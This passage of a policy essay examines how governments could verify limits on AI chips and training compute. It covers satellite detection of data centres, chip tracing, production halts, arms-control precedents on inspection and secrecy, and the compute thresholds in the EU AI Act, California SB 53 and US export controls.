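The most direct test is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognising data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Searching a whole country would also require a very low false alarm rate. If software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

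Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open analysis. A more thorough search or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than finding one without knowing where to look. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers locate large sites by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, and by searching documents such as building permits for addresses. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities Epoch AI had identified held about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below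 100 megawatts may escape its search and could together hold a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, consider sites as small as 10 megawatts mostly detectable. Epoch AI set out to map large sites from public sources, so a government searching systematically should be able to find more.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state can refuse overflights, withhold electricity records, and weaken most physical signals at some cost. Satellites can observe a site without the state's permission. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. They say they have not investigated concealment in depth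 and that this range is very uncertain.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Investigators can also start from sales records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns the chips in its sales estimates to buyers, using similar sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for capacity. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other buyers.

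Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound could be far too high, because most chips without a named owner are probably in ordinary commercial use. In Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "Other" category includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. The "China" category covers companies that bought chips through official channels and does not imply that the government owns them.

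The bound could also be too low. A million is only 5 per cent of 20.2 million, and Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain by much more than that. Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are, because Epoch AI does not record which country they are in. An inspector would still have to visit the owner and count them.

Smuggling shows how many chips can escape weaker controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for only about 300,000. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial use rather than in secret data centres, but 660,000 would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000. The United States restricted sales but did not track each chip from the factory to a monitored building, which Koopmanschap and Barten's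 regime would require.

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and improvements in distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one. They recommend doing both but relying mainly on tracking. Tracking works best for chips that inspectors can follow from the factory. For chips sold before an agreement, inspectors have to reconstruct the history from records.

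### What a hidden cluster could train

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on how quickly it can reach a prohibited amount of training compute. At the useful speed assumed earlier, about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^27 FLOP in about 8 years.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
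|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

These columns match the limits in the four proposals that set them. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10^27 and require licences above 10^25.

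To break a limit within a year, a violator would need about 80 chips for 10^24 FLOP, 800 for 10^25 and 80,000 for 10^27. If searchers can find every site with 10,000 or more chips, they would find any single site able to break the 10^27 limit within a year, but they could miss sites able to break the lower limits. Enforcing the lower limits therefore depends much more on tracking chips from the factory and on people reporting violations.

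The higher limit is easier to enforce because it permits much larger training runs at declared sites, so it is not necessarily safer. A low limit also leaves a safety margin if dangerous capabilities need far more compute, since a cluster of 10,000 chips that passes 10^24 FLOP on the third day would need another eight years to reach 10^27.

Algorithmic progress also reduces the advantage of the higher limit. If efficiency triples each year, then after just under two years, 10,000 chips running for a year could train a model that would have required 80,000 at the start. The limit would have to fall about eightfold to keep prohibiting the same model, and searchers could then no longer count on finding every cluster able to break it.

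Some proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban capacity above 10^19 FLOP per second and require licences above 10^17. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15, Miotti's ban would start at 10,000 chips and Aguirre's at 100,000, and searchers have a reasonable chance of finding clusters that large. Licensing would start at 100 chips under Miotti's proposal and 1,000 under Aguirre's, and Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites could not reliably find unlicensed clusters that small.

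A cheater could also divide 10,000 chips among ten sites of 1,000. Each site would be harder to find, but the cheater would have to keep all ten secret. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of searchers finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Finding one site could be enough to prove a breach, and that site's staff and purchase records could lead investigators to the others. Dividing the chips would also slow training unless the sites could exchange data efficiently.

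### What a production limit changes

If every new chip goes to a monitored site, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, governments only need to search for hidden capacity when the agreement begins. A halt in production achieves the same result more simply, because there are no new chips to follow. Inspectors can then draw up a balance for a fixed stock:

missing chips = chips ever made − chips verifiably scrapped − chips counted at declared sites

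If production continued at about 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter and 1 per cent were diverted, cheats would gain 80,000 each quarter, enough for eight more clusters of 10,000. If production halted, the number of hidden chips could not grow as long as inspectors kept the declared ones in place. Inspectors could then spend years checking old invoices, shipping records and customs data against a fixed total. They would also have to watch worn-out chips being scrapped, since an owner could otherwise report chips as destroyed and move them elsewhere.

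The balance can't locate a chip that was hidden before the audit. With a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, a 5 per cent error in the production total is 2 million, enough for 200 clusters of 10,000. Larger errors are possible, since SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 per cent. Even a perfect total would show only how many chips were missing.

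Counting errors matter even more if countries agree to destroy chips. Suppose a country must scrap 90 per cent of its chips, but inspectors have overlooked 5 per cent of them. If the country scraps 90 per cent of the chips inspectors know about and keeps the rest, it ends up with about 15 per cent of its original stock, roughly half as much again as the 10 per cent the agreement intended.

A production halt also prevents a cheat from replacing hidden chips as they fail. If a quarter of the remaining chips in a cluster of 10,000 fail each year, the cluster can never perform more than about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is short of 10^27. If only a tenth fail each year, it reaches 10^27 after about 17 years, compared with 8 if none fail. Failures make no practical difference under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the cluster reaches it within days.

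The audit is therefore most useful when it starts early. Companies have less reason to falsify their sales records before anyone expects an agreement. Scher and Thiergart include tracking existing chips among the measures that governments must start early. A registry set up before negotiations would make it harder for a state to divert chips during the talks.

### Estimating the size of a covert project

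The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide this way. Plan A comes from its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In a supplement on covert projects, the group considers a case in which China starts diverting chips one year before an agreement. Assuming that China diverts the chips competently and the United States enforces Plan A competently, the group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

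The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was about 1.5 million before it allowed for the chance of detection. One branch assumes a covert project with about 500,000.

The group expects a covert project of that size to progress slowly. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development in the open, roughly 200 times as many as the covert project would have. The covert project could still copy published algorithms, which is partly why Plan A favours progress from more monitored compute over progress from better algorithms.

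This reassurance depends on comparing the covert project with its legal competitors. At the speed used above, 500,000 H100-equivalents could still reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months, so the project could break the limits in all four proposals. The comparison is relevant if the main danger is that one country gains a decisive lead, but the size of the legal projects offers much less protection if a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous regardless of who else had one.

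The group believes the United States would very probably discover a covert project of this size eventually. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no such project exists, partly because they have better lie detectors and can verify AI work without exposing secrets. The group is less sure that a covert project would be detected without those technologies.

The team also acknowledges the weakness of the model. Many members had different intuitions while writing the paper, and they remain substantially uncertain. They list covert projects among the subjects where further research could considerably improve their estimates, and they hope this research will identify more ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects.

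## What inspection gives away: lessons from arms control

Inspectors could find more hidden chips and check declared ones more thoroughly if governments let them go anywhere and look at anything. Governments rarely agree to this, because an inspector looking for a forbidden training run may also learn how much computing the army uses or how a company trains its best model. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem for a century.

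### Coe and Vaynman's argument

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer an agreement that preserves their relative positions for less money. Yet such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

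They argue that a state will keep its side of a bargain only if it can tell whether its rival is doing the same, so inspectors need enough access for the risk of detection to deter cheating. But that access also reveals other information. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned weapons learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their government may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state can safely grant only limited access. An agreement is possible only if that limit still allows enough access to deter cheating.

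The minimum comes from comparing the gain from cheating with the loss from being caught. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the agreement's total value to the two sides, compared with having none, and is the most that one side can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw as punishment. G is the cheat's gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

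Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The required chance of detection is about 33 per cent if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and about 88 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance. Short training runs therefore need much closer monitoring than slow weapons programmes.

Coe and Vaynman find the maximum by adding what the inspecting state could gain by acting on the information to what the inspected state could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If the sum is greater than the total value of peace, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states. In the second example, the inspected state would refuse the 88 per cent chance of detection its rival needs, because it could safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance.

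States can avoid the problem when satellites and spies provide enough assurance without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, as opposed to an open deal, in which the inspected state cooperates. They also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race while the agreement held.

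That result is encouraging for AI, but it concerns the balance between two rivals. If a forbidden AI model would be dangerous to everyone, detecting it immediately helps little if the response comes too late. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful cheating becomes known at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rival to know about it. A government with a secret AI system might prefer to use it quietly. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

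### Iraq and the missile talks

Iraq ended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it believed the programmes continued. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have exposed his security arrangements. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him personally. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

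American officials took Iraq's refusals to give inspectors access as evidence of guilt. A government that refuses access to a data centre could likewise be either hiding a forbidden training run or protecting unrelated military work, so inspectors should be slow to assume it is hiding a training run.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles provide a better test, because the same two countries failed in 1980–83 and succeeded in 1985–87. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections in their own country, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing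 technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

The Soviet leadership had changed along with the procedure. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Soviet political leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with security. Vaynman has since given more weight to such changes. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The secrecy problem may therefore be a better explanation for the first round's failure than for the second's success.

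### Hard to distinguish, hard to isolate

In Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, the question is which technologies make the secrecy problem severe.

They rate each technology on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector can learn about matters outside the agreement.

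Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

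Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States accepted inspectors because nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about military secrets beyond the nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

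Anti-satellite weapons fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", the group with almost no agreements. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators in the late 1970s wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

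Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI until someone examines its code, and both armies and companies will use it for many purposes. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, though a government could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Chip plants, data centres and workloads

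This forecast concerns AI systems. Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI chips or the plants that make them, because their cases exclude components such as microprocessors and means of production such as factories. They believe most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would make a production limit less promising.

But a production limit applies to every AI chip, whoever buys it, so inspectors do not have to separate military from civilian use. They only have to tell AI chips from other chips, which is fairly easy today. The table adapts the two scales accordingly, and its ratings are judgements.

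| What inspectors check | What they must tell apart | Ease of distinguishing | What they might also learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants | AI chips from other chips | Fairly high today | Manufacturing methods, customers' unreleased designs |
| Data centres | Large AI clusters from other buildings | High for large sites, low for small ones | National computing capacity, location of military work |
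| Workloads | Forbidden training from permitted work | Low | Training methods, data, model weights, intelligence work |

Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difference between two bans on nuclear material. Enforcing a ban on producing it would mean inspecting a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Enforcing a ban on turning it into weapons would mean inspecting many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Chip production resembles producing the material. A training run is more like turning it into weapons, since an owner can switch a cluster from answering users' questions to training without changing anything visible from outside.

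Chip plants still hold valuable secrets, and a competitor would learn a great deal from walking through a TSMC factory, where many companies have their designs made. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for inspecting such plants. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and governments still adopted an inspection system. Inspectors would also see less when verifying a complete halt in AI chip production than when verifying a cap, because they can confirm that a memory or packaging line used only for AI chips is idle without watching how it works.

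Coe and Vaynman mention a close parallel in a footnote. Between the world wars, governments could not limit tanks and military lorries without intrusive inspections, because civilian factories could switch to making them. Spies could have checked compliance with a ban on all motor vehicles, but the civilian economy would have lost its vehicles, and no government would have agreed if that loss was too great. A halt in AI chip production could likewise be checked without intrusive inspections, but it would also deprive the civilian economy of new chips. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover such bargains, and they call for further research on them.

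### Do states limit what is easy to count?

If inspections are costly, states should prefer limits they can check from outside. Three arms agreements and one environmental treaty help to test this.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. The treaty had no inspections, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered this unimportant. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build cruisers of that size. Japan and Italy built some that exceeded the limit. A second treaty capped total cruiser tonnage in 1930, but the system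 collapsed in the mid-1930s after political changes in Japan and Germany.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. If 70 events a year were ambiguous, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. Neither number of inspections would guarantee finding a test, so the choice between them was political.

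The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments, but not underground. Both countries moved their testing underground and tested more after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

The first SALT agreement, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and missile submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides fitted several to each missile, with three on the American Minuteman III and up to ten on some Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union also replaced many older missiles with much heavier ones, which American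 critics considered an abuse of the agreement's vague wording.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to satellites, which had improved since talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe add that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and space rockets looked different, so American intelligence could tell them apart. A government that wants a verifiable limit on AI chips could pay for better sensors and also require manufacturers to make AI chips easy to distinguish from other chips.

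The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody could have monitored every refrigerator, so governments controlled production and consumption, which they calculated as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments report these quantities each year, and the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. CFC smuggling was common in the 1990s, when rich countries had stopped production but developing countries had not. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Industry also switched to other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 governments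 agreed to reduce them.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for a production limit, since it restricted widely used chemicals, including CFCs, that were made in a small number of factories. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with substitutes that did the same job without the same harm, whereas a substitute for AI chips that trained models equally well would defeat the purpose of limiting them. Hidden chips also leave no trace comparable to that of illegal CFCs, which scientists can measure from far away once they escape into the air.

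The four cases broadly support the claim that states limit what is easy to count, but states also had other reasons for their choices. Cruisers were nearly as visible as battleships, yet Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade routes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims governments pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. It shows that the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The INF Treaty is a different kind of counterexample, because it covered small, mobile missiles that satellites could easily lose track of.

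In each of the four cases, activity also moved to something the limit did not cover. Governments took eight years to agree on a cap for cruisers, eleven to agree on a size limit for underground tests, seven to agree on limits for missiles with several warheads, and 29 to agree on reducing HFCs. Some of these agreements took effect much later or were never ratified. If AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a seven-year delay would allow a gain of about 2,200-fold (3^7) on the same chips. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its limits far faster than these treaties did.

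### Better analysis also exposes more secrets

Satellites made SALT possible by giving each side more information without inspectors. According to the August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, AI could similarly help by finding forbidden training runs in data too complex for people to analyse, but the same software would extract secrets from that data. Reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, even a narrow report could help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready.

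The inspected state must also consider what a rival with better software could learn from stored data years later. It may respond by releasing less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes cheating easier to detect.

War on the Rocks proposes a design requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A power meter that records an 8-bit reading every second produces about 250 million bits a year. A filter that reduced those readings to one yes-or-no answer a month about whether a data centre obeyed the rules would pass on at most 12 bits a year. Most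 of the raw readings would be repetitive, but they would still give inspectors far more opportunity to learn things they were not meant to.

Harack and colleagues propose a system of this kind. Each data centre would have special hardware used only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the sensitive records and release only the result. The sensor in the INF talks worked on the same principle. Some of the network taps and re-running methods described earlier would also hide most of the owner's data from inspectors.

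Such a system should reduce the secrecy problem considerably when it reports compliance. If it reports a violation, the accused state will want to show that the machine made a mistake, and the accuser will want to see the evidence. Both may require the access that the filter was meant to avoid, so frequent false alarms would undo much of its benefit. The parties also have to trust the hardware, and according to War on the Rocks, it is unproven that filtering could withstand a hostile state.

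Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party with full access could, in principle, do the filtering instead and report only whether a state complied. The danger is that a state's intelligence service could penetrate the third party, as American intelligence did with the United Nations teams in Iraq. A machine that keeps no records would have less to leak than human inspectors, provided both sides can confirm that it keeps none.

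Negotiators can also exempt the most sensitive sites from inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could similarly exempt a few military data centres. But a state could still use the chips there for forbidden training runs, so the parties would have to limit the number of exempt chips. A limit on chip production would make that easier.

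### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weapons inspectors could often rely on a physical signal. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) argues that AI offers no comparable signal, because a model's weights and code don't show whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. This is a strong objection to treaties about how models behave. It is much weaker against limits on chips, because inspectors can count them, and it only partly applies to limits on training, because training affects power use and network traffic.

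A leak could also do more damage than in a weapons inspection, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, while an inspector who saw a missile factory could not take home a missile. The maximum safe level of access is therefore lower for AI workloads than for most weapons, which is a reason to prefer checks that require no access to the weights.

According to a War on the Rocks article, some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to warn its rival of its progress. The article therefore assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last, and acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong.

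Private companies own most of the chips, so governments also have to decide who inspects whom. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people working on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. The secrecy problem is worse between rival states. An American regulator that inspects an American data centre may learn trade secrets, but it does not hand military information to China. A method too intrusive for a treaty could therefore still be acceptable under national law, though it would give other countries little assurance.

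Several writers think the emphasis on secrecy is misplaced. Panda considers domestic and international politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* makes the same argument about AI weapons and adds that being countable does not make nuclear weapons easy to verify. New START, the American and Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, relied on decades of negotiation and opened only part of each arsenal to inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that the two sides must be willing to make a deal before verification details matter.

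Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult largely because each side, to protect its secrets, refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's sceptics. The INF talks fit both accounts, since new leaders and a less revealing sensor arrived at about the same time. Panda advises governments to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. SALT supports this advice, because the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space for more than a decade when the two countries signed the 1972 agreement.

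## What regulators have chosen so far

No government is known to have capped AI chip production or required inspectors to check what the chips compute. Laws in Europe and the United States impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, and American export controls restrict who may buy AI chips and the machines that make them. The threshold laws depend on knowing how chips are used, and the export controls restrict supply, so their records give some evidence on both approaches.

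### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

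California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Developers must publish a report on each new model before releasing it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

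| Law | Threshold | In force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Without undue delay | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
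| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | 72 hours | The legislature |

None of these laws limits the size of a training run. A company may train a model with 10^27 FLOP if it meets the duties, whereas the bans proposed at similar levels would prohibit training above the threshold.

The AI Act's preamble gives two reasons for using compute. It is one approximation of what a model can do, and companies know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission's 2025 guidelines concede that compute is an imperfect proxy but consider it the most suitable one at present. They let developers calculate it from the hardware, as in the formula for training compute given earlier, or from the design of the model:

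training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model trains on, and each one takes about six operations per weight. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It also reported about 31 million hours of H100 time, which at 40 per cent utilisation gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by less than a fifth. A regulator can catch an honest mistake by comparing such estimates, but both depend on the developer's figures, so a dishonest company could make them agree.

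American politicians have been less settled on compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The experts he then consulted considered training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold but advised combining it with other measures, as SB 53 does by adding the revenue test.

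### A first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and then use evaluations to decide what the developers must do. Compute suits the first task because it tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. A compute threshold also exempts small companies and universities almost automatically, because large training runs are expensive. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour.

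An imprecise measure also does less harm as a filter than as a ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, a filter only requires its developer to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban would have prevented anyone from building it. But using the threshold as a filter doesn't reduce the harm from missing a dangerous model that falls below it.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 8 × 10^23 by December 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was already below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meanwhile, the threshold covers a growing number of ordinary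 models as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above it by mid-2025.

Heim and Koessler reply that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures over time. Another reply is that the largest developers can use better algorithms too, so dangerous capabilities will probably appear in the largest models first, and regulators who examine those models would get a warning. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two years later (log 10 ÷ log 3). Those two years are useful only if regulators can act on the smaller models that follow, and the threshold gives them no means to do so.

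Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before answering. A company can use a thousand times as much inference compute on each answer without adding to the training total. Toby Ord makes this point in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and therefore expects training thresholds to become less useful. Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training, which SB 53 counts. The rest depends on how people run the finished model, so only tests that allow generous inference compute would reveal it. A regulator could require such tests for every model above the threshold, but would need another reason to examine a model below it.

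Under the European law, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose one. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, though Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. California can change its threshold only by passing a new law.

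### Export controls and the chips designed around them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

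The limits on chips use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each number processed

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

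Nvidia reduced only the link speed of its A100 and H100 chips, to 400 gigabytes per second, and could sell the resulting A800 and H800 in China without a licence. The slower links did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software its engineers had written to cut the time the chips spent waiting for data.

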